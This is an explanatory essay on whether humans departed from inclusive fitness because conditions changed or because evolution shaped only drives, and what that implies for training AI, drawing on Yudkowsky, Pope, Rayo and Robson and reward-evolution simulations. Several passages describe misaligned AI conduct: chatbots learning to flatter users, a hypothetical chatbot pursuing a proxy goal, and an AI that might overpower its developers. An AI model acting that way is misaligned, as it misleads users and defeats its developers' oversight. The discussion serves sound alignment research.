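# Did a changed environment or evolution's indirect method cause humans to depart from inclusive fitness?

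## What does each side say caused people to depart from fitness?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers leave descendants become more common over generations. It gave people strong appetites for sweet food, sex, company and the care of children, and for most of human history those appetites helped people leave descendants. Many people now satisfy them in ways that don't help them do so, such as sweetening coffee with sucralose, which has no calories, or having sex with contraception. Almost nobody sets out to spread as many copies of their own genes as possible.

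Why humans departed from inclusive fitness matters for artificial intelligence because developers train an AI by repeatedly changing it in whatever way improves its score on some measure. If selection for one thing produced creatures who want other things, training for one thing might do the same. Whether it would depends on what caused the human departure, and there are two rival accounts. One is that evolution's method was indirect, since selection shaped only genes, genes shaped only drives, and each brain learned the rest for itself. The other is that the environment changed, and the drives worked until people began to live in conditions unlike those that had shaped them. Developers who train behaviour directly would avoid the first problem, but changing conditions could still cause the second.

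### Inclusive fitness

Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the number of copies of its genes that reach later generations, through its own offspring and through those of relatives. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. In the course slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) describes the related idea of kin selection, which operates when the giver and the receiver of an altruistic act are genetic relatives.

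A small sum shows how the counting works. Any one of a woman's genes has a 1/2 chance of turning up in her child and a 1/4 chance of turning up in her full sister's child. Suppose she has two children, and her help allows her sister to raise four children instead of two. Her inclusive fitness is then

2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5

The sum excludes the sister's other two children because they would have lived without the help. If helping had left the woman with one fewer child of her own, her total would have been 1, the same as for a woman who had two children and helped nobody. So a childless aunt who raises her nephews may have reasonably high inclusive fitness, and counting only babies can overstate how far people have departed from it.

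### The other terms, by way of driving lessons

A *drive* is an inherited tendency to find something rewarding, such as sweetness or sex. Most of the remaining terms describe how a learned goal can fit one set of conditions and fail in another, and driving lessons are an everyday example.

Suppose an instructor wants a pupil to stop at red lights but gives every lesson in heavy traffic, and the pupil learns to stop when the car in front stops. That habit is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in familiar conditions but not in all conditions. A red light on an empty road is a *distinguishing case*, where the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Coverage* is the extent to which the lessons include distinguishing cases of the kind the pupil will meet later. Driving alone after the test corresponds to *deployment*, the use of a trained system outside training.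 If the new driver works nights, the roads will differ from those in the lessons, and that difference is a *distribution shift*. A driver who then runs a red light while otherwise driving well shows *goal misgeneralization*, which is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal, in new conditions, by a system whose training rewarded the intended goal. Stalling at the junction would not be goal misgeneralization, because the definition requires competence.

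The instructor uses *direct training*, because the corrections change the pupil's own driving. In an AI, direct training means adjusting the parameters that produce behaviour according to how that behaviour scores. A licensing authority that never meets a pupil could instead choose among instruction manuals, keeping the ones whose readers have the fewest crashes over a lifetime. This is *two-level* (or *bi-level*) *optimization*, in which an outer process selects the rules of an inner learning process, which produces behaviour. In the human case, natural selection is the outer process and the genome is the manual. The inner process is *lifetime learning*, the changes that experience makes in one individual's brain, and genes do not pass those changes on.

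*Feedback density* is how often a learner finds out how well it did, relative to how often it acts. The instructor comments at every junction, while the authority sees one crash record per life. Pope (2023) estimates this gap for humans in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If the brain updates twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that selection takes.

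### The original argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness," he wrote, although natural selection had optimized their ancestors for nothing else. He concluded that training an AI hard on "even a very exact, very simple loss function" (the formula that scores it during training) does not create a mind that represents that function and keeps pursuing it when conditions change. He called human evolution "the only case we know about" and said he saw deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again.

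Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case at greater length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses taste as an example. It describes selection as having "trained" our ancestors for a single goal, passing on genes. Sweetness correlated with nutrition, nutrition correlated with having children, and selection could produce a liking for sugar more easily than an understanding of diet. The supplement concludes that human desires are "brittle proxies of proxies", which diverge from the training target once people have more intelligence and technology.

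The book then applies the example to Mink, a fictional chatbot trained to delight its users. A more powerful Mink might prefer strings of nonsense text to any delighted user. Nothing in its training would have ruled this out, just as "our tastebuds weren't trained against sucralose, because our ancestors never encountered Splenda" (quoted in McAleese's *IABIED Book Review*).

Hardly anyone disputes that people fail to maximise fitness. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, points to a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children. Sperm donation can produce far more children than any other strategy available today, yet very few men are interested. The essay also notes that much of the old behaviour has survived birth control, since people still freeze eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment and plan their lives around having children.

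The human case shows that selecting hard for one thing can produce a general intelligence that wants something else, but a single case cannot show how often that happens. Dynomight uses the human example to consider whether a new system would keep doing what its makers want after circumstances change, and answers "Maybe not". Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours. To get from the weaker claim to theirs, they have to show that whatever caused humans to depart from fitness is also at work in AI training.

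### The two-level reply

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that selection could act only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, instead adjusts every parameter of the network that acts. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes likewise compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime learning to the training run. Pope concludes that the gap between human values and fitness is an easily predicted result of two-level optimization, and is therefore not evidence that direct training will leave a similar gap.

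The three disagree about how reassuring this is. Barnett and colleagues infer that with direct training "you do get what you train for". Byrnes was arguing about how engineers will build such systems, and he expects very difficult problems in giving them the right goals under either account.

Current training is also not always as direct as the reply assumes. McAleese observes that developers who train a chatbot on human preferences often first fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot against that function. This resembles the way genes fix a drive and a person then learns under it over a lifetime. The resemblance is only partial, because the second stage still adjusts the parameters that produce the chatbot's answers, and developers can stop and repair the reward function whenever they see it going wrong.

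### The answer that the environment changed

Selection worked through genomes in the Stone Age just as it does now, so its method alone cannot explain why the departure came when it did. Timing was part of Yudkowsky's case from the start. In *AGI Ruin* he noted that people broke with fitness some time after they took up farming, when contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst, far too fast for selection to respond. He also predicted that readers would object that gradient descent "has less of an information bottleneck", and thought they were ignoring the one relevant precedent. Soares likewise said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

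Set out in steps, the answer runs as follows.

1. In the conditions in which selection shaped human drives, the behaviours that those drives produced served inclusive fitness.
2. Those behaviours stopped serving fitness when conditions changed.
3. Direct training does not prevent conditions from changing after training.
4. So direct training does not remove the danger that a system will do what its trainers intended during training and something else in deployment.

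The history of the taste for sugar tests premises 1 and 2 together, because they require sweetness to have been a fair guide to useful food and later to have become a bad one. Falling birth rates are a harder test of premise 2, because any decline that began before modern contraceptives must have had some other cause. Pope objects to the human half of the argument on different grounds, saying that modern people are newly trained in modern conditions and so never went through a shift from training to deployment.

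Premise 3, taken literally, is hard to deny. Critics instead say that developers have a remedy that selection lacked, because they choose the training conditions. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders, who decide which environments their animals grow up in. The philosopher William MacAskill has similarly objected that an AI's training can include a very wide range of situations. The relevant evidence is about whether developers can cover, in training, the distinguishing cases that will arise in deployment.

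There is also a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion, because a change of conditions does this kind of damage only to a system that has learned a proxy goal. A driver who really learned to stop at red lights will still stop at one on an empty road. The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise, that direct training sometimes leaves a proxy goal in place. The two-level reply is strongest against this premise, because if frequent and precise correction reliably replaced proxy goals with intended ones, a change of conditions would not do this damage.

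Barnett and colleagues offered some evidence of this kind in November 2025. They wrote that millions of people use AIs every day in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chatbots that were meant to help their users but learned to flatter them. More controlled evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train an agent directly while the proxy and the intended goal coincide, then change the situation so that the two differ.

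The conclusion is modest even if every premise holds. Direct training could make the danger much smaller without removing it, and the four steps don't establish how bad the resulting behaviour would be.

### Three kinds of shift

"Conditions changed" can mean at least three things, and they differ in what a trainer could do about them.

A new stimulus is one that sets off an existing drive but did not exist when selection shaped that drive. Sucralose and ice cream are examples. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope replies to the ice cream example that selection could not penalise a craving for a food that none of our ancestors had met, whereas developers can show an AI the new stimulus during training and penalise the response. That works for any stimulus they can think of and produce. Mink's nonsense strings are meant as an example of a stimulus that developers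 would not think of.

A new option is an action that nobody could take before. Contraception lets people satisfy their sex drive without having children. Sperm donation could greatly increase a man's fitness, but no drive moves people to do it. An AI can gain new options through its own growth. *AGI Ruin* argues that operating at a higher level of intelligence is itself a drastic distribution shift, because it opens up choices that a weaker system never had. Some of those choices are difficult to include in training, because developers cannot give a system a real chance to overpower them, see whether it takes the chance, and correct it afterwards.

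In the remaining kind of shift, the stimulus and the action stay the same but the action has a different result. Eating as much sugar as possible helps a person who is often short of food but harms one who never is. Contraception can also belong here, depending on who chooses it. A couple who use a condom are choosing a new option, but if a government secretly put a contraceptive in the water supply, people would behave as before and only the outcome would change.

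Flattery by chatbots follows the same pattern. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* notes that praise that pleases most users and does them little harm can feed the delusions of a user close to psychosis. That user's messages may look much like thousands of others in the training data, so a developer who watches only for unfamiliar inputs could easily miss the change.

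## Why did selection produce drives rather than a desire for fitness?

Selection produced drives rather than a desire for fitness because genes can build only a little into a brain, and one person can find out only a little in a lifetime. Without these limits, someone who wanted as many surviving relatives as possible, and knew how to get them, would presumably have left more descendants than neighbours who only wanted fruit and sex. The genes behind the desire for surviving relatives would then have spread.

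### From genes to behaviour and back

Genes affect most human behaviour by way of learning. With the taste for sweet things, the steps are roughly these.

1. Genes guide the growth of a child's brain. They set up circuits that produce a reward signal when sugar touches the tongue, and learning rules by which that signal strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it.
2. The child tries things. Some of them lead to ripe figs, and the child learns where the fig tree stands and when it fruits.
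3. The child grows up, has children and helps relatives. Across the population, gene variants whose carriers ate well become slightly more common.
4. The next generation inherits the taste but has to find its own fig trees.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek note in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that genes also fix some behaviour directly, as instincts. But no instinct could encode the route to a particular tree.

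In this scheme sweetness is a primary reward, which works from birth. The sight of the fig tree becomes a secondary reward because the child has learned that it predicts figs. The psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory held that all motivation comes from a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and sex, or from things an animal has learned to associate with them. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, collects evidence that inborn rewards go well beyond such needs. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no prize. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. A learned reward also fades unless the animal keeps meeting the thing it predicts, but the appeal of exploring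 does not. So curiosity seems to be a drive in its own right, even though its effect on the number of descendants is remote.

### Fitness as a reward signal

A reward circuit that responded to fitness instead of sugar would have very little to respond to. Many of the descendants who count towards fitness are born after the individual has died. A person can count their children, but children are born years after much of the behaviour that made them possible, and the brain would have to work out which of many earlier actions helped produce them.

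One person also has too few children to learn reliably from their survival, a problem Robson (2001) describes in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. Suppose a woman feeds three children from a valley where each has a 60% chance of surviving, and three from a valley where each has a 40% chance. More children will survive on food from the worse valley about 18% of the time, and the two groups will tie about 28% of the time. Nearly half of all women who tried this would therefore learn nothing or learn the wrong thing, and each would have risked six children. A woman who goes by taste and fullness gets feedback at every meal. Robson's explanation is that inherited tastes let her rely on the experience of many individuals instead of only her own.

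Wanting descendants would also have been of little use without knowing how to get them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give the example that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, with the odds varying by the partner's age, health and other features. Mutation can easily make people like sex a little more, or prefer symmetrical faces, but producing a brain that already contains those odds is vastly harder. The same goes for food. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever group leaves more descendants, even if the way carrots affect reproduction is complicated and nobody understands vitamin A. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, whereas even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would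 fill thousands and would probably guide people less well than their tastes do.

Engineers meet the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, the method of training an artificial agent by rewarding it. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may never learn the task. One remedy is reward shaping, which Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, define as adding extra rewards when the original reward is sparse. Drives look like the same remedy, but an engineer can choose extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, because the agent still receives the original reward. A brain that rewards sweetness and sex has no original reward for fitness, so if pursuing sweetness stops promoting fitness, nothing in the reward circuit corrects the drive.

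### Adaptation-executers

Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued from this that organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. People have mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, and those mechanisms keep operating whether or not they help anyone reproduce today. A man who wants sex but not children isn't reasoning badly, because he never had the goal of spreading his genes. To understand his desires, a researcher should study the conditions in which they evolved and shouldn't expect them to increase his reproduction now. This view is compatible with both explanations of why humans departed from inclusive fitness.

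Kaj Sotala objects to describing selection as training for fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that the traits it favours keep changing. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. The toxin helps them when their neighbours have no protection. When the neighbours are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that don't make it do better. Selection can therefore favour a trait and later favour its opposite. Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, which was rewarded for winning throughout its training. On his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and people never had a fixed target to abandon.

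This seriously weakens Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which relies on selection having had a single exact target. A long series of shifting pressures might leave people with a mixture of motives even if steady training on one target would not. The objection matters less for explaining the departure itself. Even if selection had no target, one can still count whether people leave fewer copies of their genes than they could. Others have answered Sotala by accepting the biology and arguing that the danger requires only a drive that persists while its results change. Sotala grants that behaviour can drift in this way, but disputes that the human record shows an AI would, by default, go catastrophically wrong.

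### When would a designer reward food and sex?

Several economists treat drives as a design problem. They imagine a designer who wants people to have as many surviving offspring as possible and who can choose what people enjoy. The designer is a metaphor for many generations of trial and error. These economists define utility as whatever a person's choices maximise, and they ask why it includes anything besides offspring.

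Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers someone who repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs, such as two hunting grounds. Each choice yields some amount of food, and each amount leads to some average number of children. If the person's enjoyment of each amount matches that number, a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities will produce the best possible result over many repetitions, whatever the hunting grounds are like. Robson also proves that, conversely, any rule that succeeds for all possible payoffs must in effect use that same scale of enjoyment.

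Real animals can do something similar. In an experiment that Robson cites, great tits (a species of bird) chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. They gave up some food early to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the highest total that theory allows.

On this account, drives exist to help people cope with novelty, though novelty is also supposed to have defeated those drives. The model allows only one kind of novelty, in which the hunting grounds can be entirely new but the link between eating and having children stays fixed. An inherited appetite is therefore a good guide to finding food in a new place, but it may be a poor guide once food has a different effect on the number of children people have.

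Samuelson and Swinkels work out the conditions under which a designer should reward offspring and nothing else. In their model a person gets one chance to eat. Eating leads to success, meaning survival and reproduction, with probability p, and declining leads to success with probability q. The person doesn't know p or q but receives a rough signal of each and converts both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success is worth 1 to the person, and the act of eating is worth an extra y, whatever comes of it. So the person eats whenever

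y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

and the designer has to pick y. Setting y at zero would mean that people ate only because they expected it to help them reproduce.

Zero pleasure from eating is best only if, among the cases where eating and declining look equally good to the person, they really are equally good on average. A person who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would meet that condition. Anyone else would meet it only by coincidence. When it isn't met, the designer can do better by making eating pleasant or, in some cases, unpleasant.

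In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the person sees it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the person's signal about it is pure noise. When y is zero, the person succeeds 50% of the time. The best value of y is 1/3, which raises the rate to about 52.5%. Someone who knew that q was 1/3 would succeed about 55.6% of the time. The pleasure of eating therefore makes up for roughly half of the loss from not knowing q, by getting the person to eat sometimes when eating looks like a bad idea.

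The result depends on assuming that people must use one rule to interpret every signal. If selection could have given people a separate, accurate rule for each situation, rewarding success alone would have been enough. A single rule is too crude a description of a human brain, but Samuelson and Swinkels need only the weaker claim that a brain has fewer rules than situations to handle, which is hard to dispute.

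The strength of a drive therefore need not match the value of the thing it aims at. People don't need an inborn love of courtship if they like sex and can see that courtship leads to it. They do need a strong urge to cough when a drink goes down the wrong way, because they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they shouldn't.

Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain temptation. A hunter can learn a good deal about whether a particular trip is dangerous, but nobody can tell from many years of plenty whether next year will bring a famine. So it could have served fitness for people to trust their own judgement about going hunting but distrust it about eating a steak in front of them. That would explain why people find it easy to leave cashews in the pantry but hard to resist them on the table. If this is right, a struggle between appetite and judgement is not in itself a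 sign that the environment has changed.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) distinguish what long ancestral experience has established (e.g. that fatty food is a vital source of energy) from what an individual can observe on the spot (e.g. where the prey is). They ask what the designer should do under different assumptions.

| | The individual knows what ancestral experience established | The individual doesn't know it |
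|---|---|---|
| Rewards can vary with everything the individual observes | Rewarding offspring alone is enough | Reward the single right action in each situation |
| Rewards can't vary in that way | Rewarding offspring alone is enough | Reward offspring, plus an extra term for the action itself |

They think the bottom right-hand case is the closest to human beings. People aren't born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system makes for healthier children, though such mates do seem to smell good, and a list of right actions for every possible situation would be immense. They prove that in this case the designer can achieve the best possible result, given both kinds of information, by adding a separate liking for particular actions to the desire for offspring. So even a perfect designer, working for a world that never changed, would have produced creatures that cared about food for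 its own sake.

These models assume that people weigh their options and pursue the best one. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson neglects other work on evolution, and that taking this work seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Symons, Tooby and Cosmides would expect a collection of specialised mechanisms rather than one scale of enjoyment. The models also make the generous assumption that people can want offspring as such. If early humans had no such desire, or only a weak one, their other drives had to contribute more to reproduction.

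### Simulations in which rewards evolve

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman gave each creature in a simulated world two neural networks. An action network chose what the creature did, and an evaluation network rated the creature's situation. Creatures inherited the starting state of both. During life the evaluation network stayed fixed, like a set of drives, and its ratings trained the action network. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both evolution and learning than with either alone. Selection had produced workable rewards without anyone specifying them, by removing creatures that learned from bad ones.

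In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested whether such rewards could be better than fitness itself. Their agents lived in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for every time step it was not hungry, and hunger returned one step after each meal. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The corners that held food and water differed from one lifetime to the next, so each agent had to learn where they were.

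The researchers then tried 3,240 different reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents learned from their rewards over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and the researchers recorded how much fitness the agents gained. Many of these reward functions led to more fitness than the best reward function based on fitness alone. The most successful one assigned these values.

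| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reward function made thirst slightly unpleasant for a hungry agent, as did every other one that outperformed the fitness-based reward functions. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Agents did best when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, and those that found relief from thirst too rewarding drank so much that they ate too little.

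In this world, an agent that learned from fitness got its reward as soon as it ate. It struggled to learn the value of drinking, which increased fitness only through later meals. The learning method that Singh and colleagues used would find the best behaviour for any reward if given unlimited experience. The dislike of thirst helped because an agent's lifetime is finite. So a proxy can be useful even to an agent that receives immediate and accurate feedback on the real goal.

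A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food sat inside closed boxes and escaped soon after a box opened, so an agent had to open a box and eat at once. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one made opening boxes mildly attractive to a hungry agent. Agents with that reward spent the first half of life opening empty boxes and began eating efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents that learned from fitness had to start learning then.

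Selection can also settle on a reward that has no obvious connection to the goal. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, trained agents on the video game Pong under eight possible reward signals and kept those that best served each of three goals. For winning, the surviving signal rewarded the agent while the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, which is close to the goal. For losing, the surviving signal gave no reward at all, which was enough because an agent that learns nothing loses anyway.

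Abrantes and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They built a reward that always stayed aligned with fitness, because it credited an agent with the survival and reproduction of its genes, including the copies in its relatives. In two simple simulated worlds, agents trained with this reward survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary method. So an agent can learn from fitness if something outside it measures its fitness, as the computer did here. Abrantes and colleagues say such a reward is possible only in a simulation. They didn't compare it with evolved drives like the dislike of thirst, so their result doesn't conflict with the grid result.

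### Evolved rewards after a change of conditions

None of these experiments tests agents in a different world from the one in which their rewards evolved. The version with empty boxes comes closest, since food appears halfway through life. But the researchers scored each reward function over the agent's whole life, so they in effect selected for agents that could handle the change.

More recent work varies the task instead. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) used language models to write and revise reward functions as short computer programs. They trained an agent on each program and kept an agent and its reward only if no other agent scored higher on that reward. They then tested the resulting collections of agents on ten card-handling tasks that had played no part in the process. After 10,000 rounds of practice in choosing which old skill to use, the collections did better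 than agents trained for 20,000 rounds on the new task alone. The experiment shows that behaviour learned from evolved rewards can be put to new uses. Because the rules of each simulated world stayed the same throughout, it does not test what a drive does after its old link with fitness has broken.

Some environmental change is unavoidable, because animals are part of each other's environment. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when a whole population is learning and evolving, the behaviour that best serves one individual depends on what the rest are doing. The best set of rewards therefore keeps shifting and selection lags behind, so some gap between drives and fitness would exist even in a species that never invented anything.

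The size of the gap depends on how far conditions move and how heavily a drive relies on the past. One of Rayo and Robson's examples makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose people must decide how much fat to put on before winter, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount. Ancestral experience points to 10 kilos, this year's signs point to 6, and the ancestral evidence deserves three-quarters of the weight. The best choice is then

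3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9

Someone who wanted only offspring, and could judge only by this year's signs, would choose 6. The designer can get that person to choose 9 by adding a dislike of straying from 10, which works as an appetite. In the old conditions, this appetite improves people's choices on average, even though it leads them to eat more than they themselves estimate is good for their offspring.

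If winters become mild, so that 6 really is the right amount, people with the same appetite still choose 9. If the ancestral evidence had deserved only half the weight, they would have inherited a weaker appetite and chosen 8. In this model, the more reliable a drive used to be, the further it moves people from the right amount once conditions change. Rayo and Robson note that drives may no longer be the best arrangement in modern conditions, and they give contraception as one reason. The two-level structure explains why people have an appetite that pulls them towards 10, but it doesn't explain why 10 became the wrong amount.

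## When both causes are needed, what does each one contribute?

An appetite for 10 kilos of winter fat does harm only once winters become mild. Someone who wanted only offspring and knew how much fat to put on each year would come to no harm when the winters changed. The wider departure from inclusive fitness also required both a changed environment and evolution's indirect method, so it is misleading to ask which one caused it.

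### An example with two rules

The numbers in this example are invented. In the old conditions, a person chooses on each occasion between sex, which always produces a child and scores 1 for inclusive fitness, and abstinence, which scores 0. Sex gives the person 10 units of pleasure and raising the child takes away 4, leaving 6, while abstinence gives nothing. The new conditions add protected sex, which gives the same 10 units of pleasure with no child to raise, and scores 0.

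A person following rule P chooses the option that gives the most pleasure after subtracting the burden, while a person following rule F chooses whichever option yields a child. In the old conditions, both choose sex. In the new conditions, the person following P switches to protected sex, which is worth 10 instead of 6, and the person following F still chooses unprotected sex.

| | Old conditions | New conditions |
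|---|---|---|
| Rule P (what pleases most) | 1 | 0 |
| Rule F (what yields children) | 1 | 1 |

Following P instead of F causes no loss in the old conditions, and the new conditions cause no loss for someone who follows F. If the two effects added up, someone who followed P in the new conditions would lose 0 + 0 = 0. The actual loss is 1, all of which comes from combining P with the new conditions.

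In real cases, each cause can also lower fitness on its own. New conditions can hurt even someone who follows F, by making children harder to raise, and drives never tracked fitness perfectly. Suppose F scores 1 in the old conditions and 0.90 in the new ones, while P scores 0.95 and 0.40. Of the total loss of 0.60, using P instead of F accounts for 0.05 by itself, and the change in conditions accounts for 0.10 by itself. The other 0.45 arises only when both are present.

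P is also a crude model of a person, since many people still plan to have children. Real people follow something between the two rules, so the new conditions lower their score, but not to zero.

### Why neither cause has a percentage share

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explains in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 paper) why nobody can divide an outcome like this between its causes. If two men lay the bricks of a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick tells us nothing about who contributed more. Lewontin makes an exception for causes that act independently, so that their effects add up, but P and the new conditions don't act independently.

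If people calculate each cause's share anyway, the shares can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, imagine people who both smoke and drink and get 12 head and neck cancers per 100,000 person-years. Without smoking they would get 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases. Without drinking they would get 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The total is 142% because cases that needed both causes are counted twice. In the example with two rules, each cause accounts for 100% of the loss.

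Scientists often ask instead how much of the variation in an outcome each cause accounts for. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on who is in the population and where they live. If everyone follows P and half of them live in the new conditions, the conditions account for all the variation in scores. If everyone lives in the new conditions and half of them follow P, the rule accounts for all of it. If the four combinations of rule and conditions are equally common, the rule, the conditions and the interaction between them each account for a third. These shares differ even though a given rule in given conditions produces the same score in all three populations.

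Rothman and Greenland describe two farmers who reach opposite conclusions about why certain fowl grow yellow legs. The birds need both the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees that only one of them turns yellow, and concludes that the cause is genetic. The other keeps only that strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the cause is diet. People arguing about evolution and AI have disagreed for much the same reason. Some compare people before and after contraception, who have the same drives but live in different environments, so the environment looks responsible. Others compare natural selection with gradient descent, and because these are different methods, the method looks responsible.

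Some researchers still try to work out each cause's share. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility between two factors that are each either present or absent. But *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are many measures of how much a cause contributed to a single event, and that they give very different results. For example, suppose lightning hits a tree and starts a forest fire. Oxygen made a bigger difference than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started a fire anyway, whereas nothing burns without oxygen. But forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn, so the lightning came much closer to being enough by itself. Human drives resemble the oxygen and contraception resembles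 the lightning, so the choice of measure would determine which counts as the larger cause.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes a triggering cause, which comes just before an effect, from a structuring cause, which makes the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. In these terms, selection's indirect method helped to structure human behaviour by giving people a drive for sex, and contraception then triggered a departure from inclusive fitness.

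We can still call the changed environment "the" cause when asking why humans departed from inclusive fitness when they did. Waters (2007) argues in *Causes that Make a Difference* that biologists can have better reasons than their own interests for treating one necessary factor as the cause and the rest as background. Here the reason would be that human drives stayed much the same while contraceptives spread.

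Removing either cause can be enough to prevent the harm. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) reviews cases in which rapid environmental change leads animals to prefer something that lowers their fitness. Male giant jewel beetles recognise females by size, colour and bumpy texture. They mobbed discarded brown beer bottles that had bumps around the base, and ignored fertile females nearby. When the manufacturer later removed the bumps, the males went back to mating with females, without any change to their drives.

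### Feedback density and coverage

The departure required a proxy goal, but two-level optimization is only one way to produce one. Robertson and Blumstein also describe aquatic insects that lay eggs on solar panels because the panels polarise reflected light as water does. This response is presumably inborn, in which case the insects fall into the trap without any inner learning process. Direct training could also produce a proxy goal if the training cases were too similar.

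Suppose a trainer scores a learner on every choice by the number of children it yields, but only in the old conditions. P and F both choose sex every time, and after a million occasions each has a million points. A perfect score on any one occasion is equally likely under either rule, so each occasion multiplies the odds of F against P by 1, and a million of them multiply the odds by

1^1,000,000 = 1

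Scoring the learner every second would make no difference, because a learner with a perfect score has no error to correct. Training might still produce F, perhaps because F is easier to learn or because the learner started out closer to it, but the scores would not favour F.

Now let a share α of the training occasions offer protected sex as well. P scores 0 on those and 1 on the rest, so its average is

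α × 0 + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − α

while F still averages 1. Training seldom finds the very best rule, so suppose it stops once the learner is within 0.02 of the best possible average. If α is 0.01, P averages 0.99, and training may keep it. If α is 0.10, P averages only 0.90, so training can't stop there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general result of this kind for distinguishing cases that are rarer than the training's margin of error.

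Density helps once coverage is above zero. If α is 0.01, a million occasions include 10,000 on which P scores 0 and F scores 1. A trainer who used that feedback to bring the learner within 0.005 of the best average would have to eliminate P. Direct training has this advantage over selection only when cases that distinguish P from F appear in training.

Eliminating P does not guarantee that the learner ends up with F. If every case of protected sex in training involved a condom, the learner could keep P and add an exception for condoms. It would score perfectly throughout training but still choose the pill if offered it. Good coverage therefore requires the right kinds of distinguishing cases as well as enough of them.

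### Infertile partners in the old conditions

People had plenty of sex that could not lead to a child long before modern contraception. Amory (2026), in *Is Low Male Fertility Adaptive?*, estimates that a fertile couple has about a 3% chance of pregnancy from a single act, and that the average couple needs 17 to 35 acts to conceive. About 75% of randomly timed acts fall outside the fertile part of a woman's cycle. It may look as though selection always had cases that distinguished sex from reproduction and still kept the sex drive.

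For most of those acts, however, someone who cared only about having children would have behaved like someone who enjoyed sex. Ovulation in women is concealed, so a couple generally could not tell which acts might produce a child, and a person who wanted children would have preferred a 3% chance to none.

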